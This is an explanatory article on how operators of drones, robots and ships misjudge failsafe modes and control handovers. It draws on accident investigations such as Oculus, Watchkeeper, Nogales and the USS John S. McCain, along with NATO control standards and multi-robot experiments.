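In April 2017, a pilot on a ship in the North Sea lost a Falcon 8, an eight-motor inspection drone. AAIB (2017), a bulletin of the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, gives the pilot's account. The drone had passed its hover checks and was about 30 meters from the ship when it appeared to enter "Come Home High", its lost-link mode. The pilot switched to height mode and then manual mode, but the drone did not respond and descended into the sea.

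The pilot evidently believed that choosing a more direct mode would restore control. That is a sound approach in an airliner, where the controls are connected to the aircraft, but if the drone had lost its link, it could not have received either command. The manufacturer later tested the software, the drone and the ground station and found no fault, so it is still uncertain whether the drone was in the mode the pilot thought it was.

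On October 24, 2016, an operator launched a Stalker XE aircraft at Mount Disappointment, in the Australian state of Victoria, on a flight that ended in an accident. The aircraft was meant to rise on four rotors to 300 feet and then change to forward flight. Instead, it climbed into a gap in the radio coverage directly above the ground antenna and lost its link. Its software correctly commanded a return to the launch point. One second later, a coding error produced another command that kept the aircraft hovering.

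After about five minutes the operator selected "abort", noticed that the link was down, and moved the antenna. When that did not help, the operator switched to a second radio, which restored the connection. The operator thought that the ground station would keep sending "abort" until the aircraft acknowledged it, but the station did not, and the operator could no longer select the command. The designers had meant the wiring to carry the current for vertical flight for two minutes. After 11 minutes it overheated, the power failed, and the aircraft fell to the ground.

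The Oculus accident happened on February 29, 2016, while VITO, a Belgian research organization, was flying the drone from Weelde airfield. The link had dropped out nine times during the preflight checks. The crew thought they had caused the dropouts by standing between the antennas, and they took them as a sign that the warnings worked. Investigators later tried to block the signal with a person, then with a car, and then by pointing the ground antenna the wrong way, but the link held each time. A badly fitted cable inside the aircraft had caused the dropouts.

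Soon after takeoff the link began to fail, and the crew ordered the drone to circle. It circled until a longer dropout put it into SAFE mode, which leads to an automatic landing. Because of a software flaw, any new dropout during the landing sent the drone back into SAFE mode, so it climbed away and had to start the landing again.

Then the drone's flight-time limit expired. The crew had set the limit to 60 minutes but had not reset the clock after the ground tests, which left only 20 minutes at takeoff. Once the limit has passed, a drone that breaks off a landing stays in SAFE mode until the operator resets it. The manufacturer, UAV Navigation, designed it this way so that an operator could interrupt the landing and fly by hand. Without a link, the crew could neither reset the mode nor fly the drone by hand. It flew south-southwest at about 4,000 feet and passed within 4.5 nautical miles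 and 800 vertical feet of an airliner near Brussels. When its engine stopped, it came down in a French field about 200 kilometers from Weelde, and nobody was hurt.

The Oculus had a parachute. Before the flight, the crew had left its automatic options off because a parachute landing might damage the drone and they considered the automatic landing safe enough. During the emergency, they did not press the manual release because they understood that it needed a working link. It did, but the ground station would have held the command and sent it first as soon as the link returned, which happened briefly a few times. VITO says its training never covered this.

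The Stalker's operator wrongly believed that a command would wait for the link to return. The Oculus crew made the opposite mistake about a command that would have waited. Buttons do not show whether their commands will wait. The Oculus crew's mistake mattered more, because pressing the parachute release would probably have ended the flight close to the airfield, whereas the coding error would have blocked the Stalker's operator even after the link came back.

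### Watchkeeper and the abandoned landing

An operator can also misjudge a failsafe when the link is working. Watchkeeper's crew send commands from a ground station instead of flying it with a stick, and the aircraft's computer moves the controls. During a landing, the computer checks for problems. If it finds one, it aborts the landing and the aircraft climbs away for another attempt.

The computer also has to detect touchdown without a switch on the main wheels, because Thales, the manufacturer, feared that rough landing strips would break one. Normally, the software opens a "ground touch window" at 1 meter above the runway and starts checking for a touchdown. It compares vertical acceleration with how fast the nose is pitching down. If the difference is large enough, it registers a touchdown, checks whether the aircraft has bounced, and then uses the tail surfaces to push the nosewheel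 onto the runway. This command puts the aircraft into a dive if it is still in the air.

On October 16, 2014, thunderstorms were approaching West Wales Airport as a crew prepared to land an aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's report on the official inquiry. The crew worried that the laser altimeters would give inconsistent readings over a wet runway and cause the aircraft to abandon its landing, so they selected an override for that problem. They also selected "master override", which prevents every automatic abort. In turbulence, the computer registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up, and the aircraft pitched down and crashed.

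The landing system indicated that the aircraft had landed. The crew learned otherwise when they heard a "crash" call on the control tower's frequency.

The override could make a false touchdown more likely, though it did not produce this one by itself. According to the Defence Safety Authority, if the master override is on and the computer detects a disagreement between the altimeters late in the approach, the ground touch window opens at 20 meters instead of 1. That would explain how the computer could register a touchdown at a height where it would not normally check for one. The crew had turned the override on to make sure of a landing, but as with the Patriot launchers on standby, the precaution removed a protection against a different accident.

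A second crew used the master override a year later at Boscombe Down, in fog, after the aircraft had abandoned two landings. The altimeters measured the distance to the cloud just below the aircraft, and the computer registered a touchdown at about 325 feet. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) explains that the software first treated this as a bounce. Normally the aircraft would have aborted a few seconds later. With the override on, it continued its approach, and at about 23 feet it pitched down into the runway. The crew had selected the override only about five minutes earlier, so they can hardly have forgotten it, but they did not fully understand what it would do.

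The aircraft numbered WK050 crashed on June 13, 2018, after the opposite error, in which the computer did not register a landing. The BBC's *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals* describes how the aircraft touched down too far along the runway and veered to the right. As it neared the end of the runway, it automatically aborted the landing, powered up its engine and climbed. The pilot cut the engine at 12 meters, and the aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree less than a mile from a school that was holding a sports day.

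The inquiry named the engine cut as the cause. UAS Vision's *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth* quotes a passage saying that if the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its climb and they could have ordered another landing. In form, this was a mode error, because cutting the engine suits an aircraft that is running off a runway, as this one had been a few seconds earlier. But the news accounts do not give the pilot's reasons. The pilot may have believed that the aircraft was out of control, or recognized the climb and thought it too dangerous with a school nearby. Calling the engine cut the cause also leaves out why the computer failed to register a landing that had taken place.

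### How much the crews had to know

A Watchkeeper crew needed to know many rules to predict whether the aircraft would land. The Defence Safety Authority lists 21 causes of an aborted landing, including the crew's own abort command. Crews can override 12 of these individually, using 11 overrides, and the master override covers everything except the crew's own command. Two overrides had their names swapped, so a crew had to select "altitude deviation" instead of "ground proximity" to stop false warnings that the aircraft was too close to the ground. The crew at Boscombe Down selected the correct override because they followed their reference cards.

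The aircraft had already surprised its crew before the master override. When it abandoned its first landing, the crew repeated the "land" command, expecting it to rejoin the approach. Instead, the aircraft turned back toward the start of the landing route, and the crew had to abort manually.

Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who headed the Defence Safety Authority, wrote that Thales's user documents wrongly described Watchkeeper as an all-weather aircraft, which had probably led operators to expect too much of it. Since 2013, Thales had limited its own flights in West Wales when there was cloud at the point where the landing begins, but nobody had told the Army crews at Boscombe Down about this, The Register reports.

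Ripley's *UK safety watchdog highlights Watchkeeper UAV shortfalls* reports that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, who later headed the authority, criticized Thales and the Ministry of Defence for "providing a disproportionate level of complexity to those who fly Watchkeeper". He also faulted them for not fully understanding the aircraft themselves, which makes it unreasonable to expect a crew to understand it fully.

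Felton was writing about two crashes in early 2017, which investigators attributed to ice in an airspeed sensor and a computer failure. He saw common themes in a third crash, which Ripley dates to June 13, 2017, but which is probably the WK050 crash of June 13, 2018. His criticism therefore applies to Watchkeeper as a whole and is weaker evidence about why the pilot of WK050 cut the engine.

### Misjudged failsafe or malfunction?

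Several of these aircraft had faults, and their operators were also mistaken. One way to separate the two is to ask whether an operator who knew every rule and setting, and remembered them under stress, would have avoided the accident. If so, ignorance of the design played a part in it; otherwise, the accident was a malfunction from that operator's point of view.

A recent crash of an uncrewed fighter jet seems to be a clear malfunction. The jet, a YFQ-42A that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after takeoff on April 6, 2026. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a review traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. The company corrected the software, and flights resumed in May. The autopilot was a new design (Aviation Week, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot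 Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, 2026) and is separate from the mission software that carries out a human operator's directions (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, 2026). None of these accounts mentions a false belief about a mode, and even perfect knowledge of the modes would not have corrected the miscalculation.

The Vapor 55 is at the other extreme, because everything worked as designed except the link, and operators have to expect lost links. A pilot who knew where "home" was would not have taken off. The pilot of WK050 could also have saved the aircraft by knowing that it was going around and leaving it alone, even though the computer had failed to detect the landing.

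The other cases are mixed. Perfect knowledge of the intended design would not have overcome the Stalker's coding error, though the operator might have noticed the lost link sooner if they had expected it directly above the antenna. The Oculus crew could not have known about the flaw in the landing software, but they could have known that the dropouts on the ground were a warning, how much flight time was left, and that the parachute command would be delayed. The Falcon 8 cannot be classified because nobody found out what happened to it.

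The two Watchkeeper crashes under master override are the hardest to classify. The computer followed its program, so in a narrow sense nothing malfunctioned, but investigators of the second crash called the program's logic flawed. Although crews could know that the override removed every automatic abort, they had little way of knowing that the system might register low cloud as a runway.

In the cases that do involve a false belief, the behavior was part of the design, its settings dated from before the emergency, and ordinary use would not have revealed the operator's mistake. An operator who misunderstands what the joystick does finds out within seconds of takeoff, but she may fly for months without a long dropout and can be wrong the whole time about what the aircraft would do in one.

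### Settling more before takeoff

If operators can't be relied on to recall a setting in an emergency, someone can at least check it beforehand. After losing the Vapor 55, its operator added checklist steps for verifying flight plans and entered data, and began looking into separate tracking devices. The manufacturer kept north as the default hemisphere because it judged that a changeable default could interfere with preflight checks. ATSB's chief commissioner, Greg Hood, advised operators to expect lost links and prepare for them. The drone operator could prepare by cutting the link on purpose over an empty field and watching what each of her drones does, which would test both the software and her beliefs about it.

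Such a test might also have caught the flaw in the Oculus. UAV Navigation had demonstrated the emergency procedures in flight on the original model, but nobody repeated the full set after the company modified the software. The Air Accident Investigation Unit (Belgium) recommended that the aviation authority also require such demonstrations for modified aircraft.

The Belgian investigators also found that the flight permit required the drone to have safety provisions for a failed radio link, and the drone had them, but the permit did not require anyone to switch them on. They recommended that essential safety features be on by default, so that a crew would have to turn them off deliberately. This would protect a crew who had forgotten about the parachute or never learned how it worked. But the parachute would then open automatically after a five-second dropout, which would surprise a crew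 who did not know about the default.

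## Handing a vehicle from one control station to another

An operator who expects to lose her link to a drone can sometimes hand control to someone with a better link. For example, the drone may be about to fly behind a ridge, where a colleague on the far side has a control station that can also steer it. A successful handover prevents the link from dropping, but a failed one may leave both operators in control of the drone, or neither.

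People can lose track of who has authority over a vehicle. This can happen between two consoles in one room, between two ground stations, or between a distant operator and someone beside the vehicle, like the operator on the dock and the towboat's captain in California.

### Five steps of a safe transfer

A safe transfer of the second drone would have five steps.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong without it |
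|---|---|---|
| Request | She asks her colleague to take the second drone | He takes a drone she is still using, or the wrong one |
| Matching | He sets his controls to agree with hers | The drone obeys his controls in whatever position they happen to be |
| Acceptance | He says he is ready, and control passes to his station | She lets go and nobody is flying |
| Confirmation | He makes a small turn, and both check that the drone follows | Each is wrong about which station has control |
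| Release | She says the drone is his and stops standing by | Either of them may later steer it, thinking the other has finished |

Matching has to come before acceptance because the drone responds to the receiving operator's controls as soon as control passes. The operator handing over the drone releases it last so that she can take it back if the small turn fails.

### Nogales, 2006

On April 25, 2006, an uncrewed Predator B aircraft crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, after a transfer of control between two consoles in the same room. Nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft, and employees of its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) gives the sequence of events, and its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) analyzes the consoles.

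The pilot sat at the first console, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. Both consoles had the same levers, but the condition lever did different things depending on which console was controlling the aircraft.

| Position of the lever | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Widens the camera's iris |
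| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle, which locked the iris. If the second console then took over the aircraft, that same position would stop the engine without anyone touching the lever.

The pilot had taken over from a colleague at 3:00 that morning, after a normal briefing. Soon afterwards, a screen on the first console went blank and then came back with frozen data. He told the agent that he needed the second console, and the agent left the room. He was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, which required him to match the second console's levers to the first's and to have pilots in both seats, ready to switch back.

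| Time | What happened | What could have revealed the error | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | The pilot prepared to switch consoles | The checklist step for matching the levers | He skipped the checklist |
| 3:32:57 | Control passed to the second console, and the fuel valve closed | A second person comparing the levers | The technician, who should have acted as copilot, was not doing so |
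| 3:33:01 | An engine-out warning appeared | The message and a warning tone | The display did not rank its warnings, and every fault had the same tone |
| 3:33:48 | A speed warning appeared, and the nose pitched up and then down | The aircraft's failure to hold its altitude | The pilot noticed the loss of altitude, but his main display showed no engine data |
| 3:35:03 | The ground station lost all data and video | The lever, still in the middle | An instructor noticed the wrong setting, but only after arriving from another building |

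The technician heard the tone but thought it meant the satellite link had failed. The pilot thought the second console had frozen too. This was reasonable because a log had recorded 16 freezes since December, on both consoles, and two had occurred just before this flight. The system did not display a message when a console froze. Recorded data later showed that the second console had been working, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognized the problem quickly.

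Instead, the technician switched off the ground transmitter to start the aircraft's lost-link procedure. The aircraft was supposed to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course, but it could not climb without engine power. To save its battery, it had already shut down its satellite link and the transponder that reported its altitude. It glided too low for the ground station's radio to reach it, so the instructor could not correct the mistake.

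Air traffic controllers came to share the false belief and expected the aircraft to follow its usual lost-link course at 15,000 feet. The pilot told them that he had lost the link, but not that the aircraft had descended below its reserved airspace.

The pilot knew which console was in control when he made the transfer. He was mistaken about the state of its controls, and only later began to doubt that the console was working. He had flown the older Predator A for 519 hours, but its console has no condition lever. He had only 27 hours on the Predator B, had not completed the training exercises on handovers, and was allowed to fly it only with an instructor in the room.

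The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause. But the console's design also made the error easy to make. In 2004, a US Coast Guard crew had accidentally shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft by switching positions, but restarted it.

A design change proposed after the crash would block a transfer while the levers were in different positions. The NTSB had not received enough detail to evaluate it. The block would guard against a hurried pilot forgetting to match the levers, but it could also delay his switch away from a frozen console. The display would therefore need to show him which lever to move.

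### The USS John S. McCain, 2017

Unlike the Nogales pilot, who meant to transfer control, the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain transferred its steering by accident. On August 21, 2017, the ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The destroyer was crewed, but the accident is relevant to uncrewed vehicles because investigators reconstructed, minute by minute, how the crew came to believe the wrong station was in control.

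The helmsman normally steered from the helm, and a second sailor controlled the engines from the lee helm beside it. The steering system was in backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, a crew member was moving engine control between stations and unintentionally moved steering to the lee helm as well. The NTSB found that the lee helm had probably taken control of steering without any action at the helm.

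The helmsman could no longer steer and believed the steering had failed. Steering was still available at the lee helm, but the crew did not realize this. The ship needed some right rudder to hold its course, and without it the bow began to swing left. The throttles for the two propeller shafts were also at different settings, which tightened the turn.

The crew then moved control to after steering, a compartment near the stern with its own steering controls. According to the US Naval Safety Command, the rudder setting there was already 33 degrees left, and the helmsman taking over did not know this. When after steering took control, the rudder swung hard left. As at Nogales, the receiving station's controls were set wrongly for the vehicle at the moment of transfer. The crew transferred control several more times, although neither the steering nor the engines had broken down.

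The collision happened about three minutes after the crew reported losing their steering, GlobalSpec reports. The crew's emergency procedures required them to warn nearby ships, but they had not done so. NTSB officials quoted in the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* said the tanker's captain could not reasonably have recognized the danger in time.

The ship had an emergency button that restored manual steering at the bridge's control console. The NTSB concluded that if the crew had pressed it when they thought the steering had failed, they would have regained control and probably avoided the collision. They would not have had to work out first which station was steering. A drone team could use a similar command that always returns control to one agreed station, provided everyone knows which one it is.

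The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed backup manual mode as a contributing factor because the mode allowed an "unintentional, unilateral transfer of steering control". The lack of a safeguard against such transfers explains the first transfer better than the later one to after steering, which was deliberate. To prevent the hard left turn, someone would have had to check the rudder setting at after steering before that station took control.

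### Levels of control in NATO's standard

On the destroyer, all the steering stations belonged to one ship, but drones from different manufacturers or countries can be handed over only if their control stations use compatible messages. STANAG 4586, a NATO standardization agreement, specifies such messages and defines five levels of interoperability.

| Level | What the station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive images or other sensor data indirectly |
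| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload, such as a camera |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except during launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

These levels describe a station's access to an aircraft, not the aircraft's level of autonomy. They are independent of one another, so the operator could fly the second drone at level 4 while her colleague controlled its camera at level 3. Levels 3 to 5 can also be limited to control only or monitoring only.

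NATO's draft of the agreement's third edition describes how a station requests control. The station sends a message that identifies the aircraft and the level and kind of access requested. The software that connects the aircraft to the control stations replies with the access it has granted. If another station already has control, the software refuses an ordinary request. The new station can instead send an override, which succeeds unless the station in control is also asserting one.

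A station keeps control until it gives it up, disconnects or is overridden. This is safer than the arrangement on the destroyer's bridge, because a station must specifically request an override to take control from another. But the station flying the aircraft can take the camera from another station with an ordinary request, so a camera operator who does not know this rule might think the camera has failed.

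The draft allows but does not require stations to monitor all replies on the network, including those meant for other stations, to track which station controls each aircraft. A designer could therefore follow this part of the draft and still leave an operator unaware of a transfer between two other operators.

Stations use the request and reply messages to ask for, grant and give up control, but neither message has a field for the positions of the controls. This omission matters less when stations command altitudes, headings and waypoints than when they use levers. Even so, a new station might send an altitude that was suitable ten minutes ago but is now below the top of a ridge.

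NATO published a later edition in April 2017. It still covers control by units other than the one responsible for the aircraft, according to GlobalSpec. It does not set standards for operators' proficiency, so compliance is not evidence that the person receiving a drone knows how to fly it. The Nogales case had already shown that experience on one type can leave a pilot not fully prepared for another, even one from the same manufacturer.

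It is not entirely clear which technical rules are now in force. A standards catalog lists NATO's *STANAG 4586* (2017) as current, but lists NATO's *AEP-84 Volume 2* (2017), which contains the interface details, as superseded in 2021 by AEP-97. The override rules in the earlier draft may therefore have changed.

NATO is also developing a standard for uncrewed vessels, STANAG 4817. In June 2025, participants in a Baltic Sea exercise used it to share vehicle positions and contacts in a common format, according to Janes' *STANAG 4817 completes NATO’s MUS jigsaw* (2025). The standard, which also covers assigning tasks to vehicles and receiving their reports, was still awaiting ratification that October. A receiving operator could use shared positions to find a vessel, but not to determine whether their station had control of it.

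The U.S. Army's own specifications, which build on STANAG 4586, expand the handover process so that one station can interact with several aircraft at once. If the drone operator could hand over all three drones together, she would save time when she was busiest. But her colleague would need to match his controls to three aircraft and learn what each was doing, including that the third was already flying home.

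## Tracking different modes across many kinds of vehicle

An operator who takes over three drones has to find out which mode each one is in, then keep track as the modes change. If each of *n* vehicles can be in any of *m* modes, the fleet has *m*<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations. With four modes each, eight vehicles have 65,536 combinations and 16 have more than four billion.

These numbers matter for model checking, which may have to search all the combinations. An operator needs only one belief about each vehicle's mode. If the number of vehicles doubles, she has twice as many beliefs to maintain and half as much time for each, so the practical limit is how often she can check each vehicle.

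### How quickly beliefs go out of date

A simple calculation illustrates this, with invented numbers. Suppose that each vehicle changes mode at random moments, λ times per minute on average, without announcing it. The operator checks each vehicle every *T* minutes. The chance that a vehicle has not changed *s* minutes after a check is *e*<sup>−λ*s*</sup>. At a random moment, the last check is equally likely to have been at any time in the past *T* minutes, so the average chance that the vehicle has not changed since then is

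(1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *e*<sup>−λ*s*</sup> d*s* = (1 − *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>) / (λ*T*)

and the chance that her belief is out of date is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *e*<sup>−λ*T*</sup>) / (λ*T*).

This slightly overstates the problem, because it ignores vehicles that change mode and then change back before she looks.

Suppose λ is 0.1, so each vehicle changes mode about once every ten minutes, and each check takes 15 seconds. The last column also assumes that the vehicles change mode independently and that she checks them in a fixed order.

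| Vehicles | Time between checks of the same vehicle | Chance that one belief is out of date | Average number of out-of-date beliefs | Share of time when every belief is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 s | 4% | 0.11 | 89% |
| 8 | 2 min | 9% | 0.75 | 45% |
| 16 | 4 min | 18% | 2.8 | 4% |

Going from eight vehicles to 16 nearly quadruples the number of out-of-date beliefs, because there are twice as many beliefs and each is out of date almost twice as often.

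If alerts made her notice three out of four changes, her belief about a vehicle would be out of date only when she had missed its latest change. With 16 vehicles, the average number of out-of-date beliefs would fall from 2.8 to 0.7, about the same as for eight vehicles without alerts. But false alarms would take up some of the time she needs for checking.

Real operators do not check their vehicles at regular intervals. Suppose the drone operator flies her second drone by hand for five minutes without looking at the others. Each of the others has a 39 percent chance of changing mode, and the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. The calculation also assumes that every check succeeds, but airline pilots in the simulator often looked at a wrong mode without recognizing it. An operator who knows what triggers a change can do better than calculated, for example by looking more often at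 a drone whose battery is low.

### One order, several behaviors

If all the vehicles are the same model, an operator who learns what "hold" means for one has learned it for all. In a mixed fleet, "hold" might make a small helicopter hover, a fixed-wing drone circle and a ground robot stop in the middle of a path. An operator who knows all three meanings may still apply one to the wrong vehicle when busy.

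*MOSAIC* provides a real example, with robots tested in a Swiss quarry as a rehearsal for exploring the Moon. Each order is a point on a shared map, labelled with the kind of work to do there. Two of the robots had scientific instruments, and they carried out the same orders differently.

| Order | Donkey, a four-legged robot | Husky, a wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ground measurement | Uses a spectrometer, a microscope or both, as the operator chooses | Always measures with X-rays |
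| Rock measurement | Offers the same choice of instruments | Grinds away the surface, then measures with X-rays |

A geologist who wanted a rock's surface left intact would therefore need to know which robot would carry out the order. At the highest level of autonomy, the robots divide the points among themselves. Each calculates how useful it would be at every open point, based on its abilities, distance and battery, and skips a point if another robot has registered a higher value for it. Unless the operator assigns the points herself, she has to check the map to see which robot has claimed the rock.

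Failsafes also differ between vehicles. Suppose one operator were flying the three aircraft from the 2016 accidents together, and a radio fault cut all their links for seven seconds. The Vapor 55, if it was following a route, would keep following it. The Oculus would climb at full throttle toward its preset altitude, and the Stalker, if it was still in its vertical launch, would turn back to its launch point. When all three links returned at once, two of the aircraft would be in new modes.

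Vehicles also report with different delays. If one vehicle's reports arrive a minute late, the operator can learn only what it was doing a minute ago, even if she checks perfectly. In the fleet of 16, the chance that her belief about that vehicle is out of date rises from 18 to 25 percent. If the display does not show how old each report is, she may trust the late one as much as the others.

### Experiments with robot teams

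Several experiments have tested how people manage more than one robot, mostly by measuring the team's performance. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) describes four experiments with 80 people, in which participants were never asked what mode a robot was in.

In the first, 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems, which stood in for the demands of other robots. They either drove the robot directly or gave it a series of waypoints to follow. The robot occasionally got stuck. Without an alert, people took significantly longer to deal with a stopped robot when it had been following waypoints than when they had been driving it. An alarm with a flashing icon removed this difference. More autonomy had evidently let people look away for longer, as intended, but they needed the alarm to notice when the robot stopped.

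The second experiment shows that people may stop checking robots in turn. Twenty-three participants guided three simulated robots to goals that kept appearing in new places. Goodrich and colleagues had expected them to attend to one robot after another. In the most complex environment, when at least two robots needed direct steering, participants instead spread the robots out, guided whichever was near a goal and ignored distant goals. They did better than the researchers had predicted. But an operator who manages a fleet this way may leave one vehicle unchecked for a long time, and the average time between checks would not show this.

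The third experiment is closest to mode confusion, because the robots could change behavior without an order. Eleven people managed three robots that had to tag three opponents in a maze, and each tag required two robots to be close to the opponent at once. From time to time, a game of Tetris interrupted the participants, and they could not see or control the robots while it lasted. The researchers compared five setups, from direct steering to robots that wandered by themselves, followed any opponent they met and freed themselves when they got stuck.

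Automatic changes of behavior tended to improve the team's performance, and participants learned to use them. In one setup, many waited until a wandering robot began to follow an opponent and then sent a second robot to help. A change that the operator did not order can therefore provide useful information if the operator knows the rule behind it and sees it happen. The researchers measured how often the robots were near an opponent and how long the game lasted, but not whether people returning from Tetris knew which robots were now wandering and which were following.

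In *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, Lewis and Sycara tried to measure participants' awareness of the robots' positions and surroundings, but not of their modes. Participants searched a simulated disaster site for victims and marked each one on a map. The researchers took accurate marks as a sign of good awareness, because to place a mark accurately a person has to work out where the robot is, which way it and its camera are pointing, and where the victim is relative to nearby landmarks.

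In their first experiment, 45 people worked with four, eight and then 12 robots. One group steered the robots and looked for victims. Another only looked for victims while the robots followed prerecorded paths. A third only explored, so it marked no victims. The group that only looked for victims found more of them and marked them more accurately than the group that also steered, but accuracy fell in both searching groups as the number of robots grew.

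In the second experiment, 60 pairs of people each worked with 24 robots. Software planned the robots' paths for half the pairs, and the other half planned them by hand. Pairs with the software again found more victims and marked them more accurately. They also took less time to mark a victim after it first appeared on camera. But once they had selected the robot that could see the victim, they took longer to mark it than the pairs who planned by hand.

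Lewis and Sycara suggest that planning the paths themselves helped people keep track of where each robot was and which way it faced, whereas leaving the planning to software gave them more time to watch the cameras. If so, automation shifted their attention from one kind of information to another, and a mission could find more victims while its operators knew less about their robots. The marks are not enough to confirm or rule out this explanation, because people with a lighter workload also had more time to place them carefully.

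The marks were less accurate with a different kind of automation, in which the robots took panoramic pictures for people to look through later instead of streaming video. Reduced awareness might explain this, but people with live video could also drive closer to a victim, which makes distance easier to judge. People with live video found the most victims with eight robots and fewer with 12, though the result does not show whether they had lost track of the robots or were short of time.

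In *Human Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman (2006) found that people controlling several vehicles were slower when they had to switch strategies. The delay was smaller with a flexible interface for delegating tasks than with one that offered only fixed sequences of automated behavior. Slower responses do not show that people were wrong about a mode, but an operator working out a new plan has less time to check each vehicle's mode.

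*Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) uses the same idea of delegation in a design for one soldier to supervise two ground robots and a surveillance helicopter. The soldier can give a robot a broad or detailed task and decides when the automation takes over more of the work. Freedy and colleagues share Billings and Woods's worry about automation that adapts unpredictably, but they proposed experiments rather than reporting any. In Goodrich and colleagues' game, the robots adapted without approval and performance tended to improve, perhaps because there were few rules and mistakes had minor consequences.

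### Operators who knew their robots well

Field missions better show what a mixed team demands, though with far fewer people. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) analyzes 16 search missions with real robots. Four were earlier hour-long runs in caves. The other 12 were half-hour runs on an outdoor course in Brisbane, where a single operator looked for objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin. Most runs used two all-terrain robots and a Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics.

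The two operators were very experienced, each having taken part in roughly 100 runs with the system. They could direct the robots in six of the 12 runs, but could only review what the robots had found in the others. Operators and robots together found 90 of 96 objects, and the robots alone found 81.

In interviews after each run, the operators described trouble understanding the robots. Robinson and colleagues write that operators were at several points "unable to decipher their intention", but their example is weak evidence for this. The operator complained that robots got stuck outdoors because the software treated large open spaces as unexplored areas. He had evidently worked out what the robots were trying to do, and disagreed with it. Other remarks are better evidence of surprise. An operator wrongly expected the robots' chosen paths to leave them too little time to cover the course.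 On another run, the operator was surprised that a robot got past a narrow gap and then did not continue. Its software had generated no further task there.

An operator might also misread a robot that is working as designed. A robot could head back toward the base because its battery is low, because it needs to get within radio range to exchange data, or because it is carrying data for another robot. These modes have different consequences for the mission, but the robot's track on a map might look the same in each.

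One operator said that when a robot had a motor fault, he had no way of knowing until "I get to that robot and see that it hasn't moved". He wanted an alert. He had this problem even though his team had only three robots and he knew them well. The supervisors in Hardin and Goodrich's study had the same problem when simulated searchers finished their work and stood idle.

The runs also give a rough idea of how long a change in a robot might go unnoticed. When operators were directing the robots, they looked at a picture an average of 1 minute 43 seconds after the robot detected an object, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not direct the robots. In the simple calculation, a change goes unnoticed on average for half the time between checks, so the longer delay corresponds to checking each robot about every three and a half minutes. The comparison is loose, because the operators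 were not trying to review pictures as fast as possible and might look at a robot sooner than at its pictures.

Watching the robots work alone made the operators trust them more and want to intervene less. This was reasonable given how well the robots had done, but an operator who expects to intervene less may also check less often. The researchers did not ask operators during a run what each robot was doing, so the missions do not show how often the operators were wrong about it.

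### Three levels of control at once

The MOSAIC team was larger and more varied, and its operator could control it at three levels. At the mission level, the operator changed the list of objectives, which could affect the plans of every robot. At the task level, the operator told one robot to go somewhere or perform a prepared action, such as digging a small trench. At the driver level, the operator steered a robot directly. The operator could have different robots at different levels at the same time.

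One of the five robots suffered water damage before the final 40-minute test, so the operator supervised four, with scientists at a second station choosing exact measuring points. The share of the mission that each robot spent under direct steering varied widely:

| Robot | Job | Time under direct steering |
|---|---|---|
| Dilly, four-legged | Scouting | 0.1% |
| Husky, wheeled | Measuring | 4.3% |
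| Donkey, four-legged | Measuring | 12.4% |
| Spot, four-legged | Scouting | 17.0% |

Dilly was nearly always autonomous, but the operator could have inferred little about Spot from that. A software and network fault kept Spot from running its autonomous program during the first part of the mission, so the team used it as a mobile camera. Donkey needed hand steering mainly to get into position before a measurement.

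The operator was busy for 78.2 percent of the mission. Steering took 31.4 percent, troubleshooting 19.5 percent and active monitoring 27.3 percent. This left about 11 minutes of monitoring for four robots, some of which went to looking for objectives because the damaged robot was the one that could detect rocks automatically. The researchers recommend adding a second person to steer and having software put the operator's open tasks in order. A second person would let the first keep checking the other robots, but the two would have to keep track of who was controlling which robot.

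Husky's software recorded the robot as planning for 80.8 percent of the mission and idle for another 8.9 percent, when it was actually driving around and measuring the ground. The researchers think the program had probably failed to receive confirmation that Husky had claimed its objectives. An operator who trusted this record would have replaced a correct belief with a false one at every check, so checking more often would not have helped. The control station had a panel showing the state of each robot's program, but the researchers do not report what the operator thought Husky was doing, and they did not test mode awareness. The operator could also watch Husky through its camera, which might have revealed the mistake.

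The false labels also distorted the results. The robots appeared to be out of action for 52 percent of the mission with Husky included and 37.8 percent without it. The team's "autonomy ratio" of 86 percent measures how little of the robots' time went on steering and troubleshooting, but not whether the operator understood what the robots were doing the rest of the time.

### When many vehicles change together

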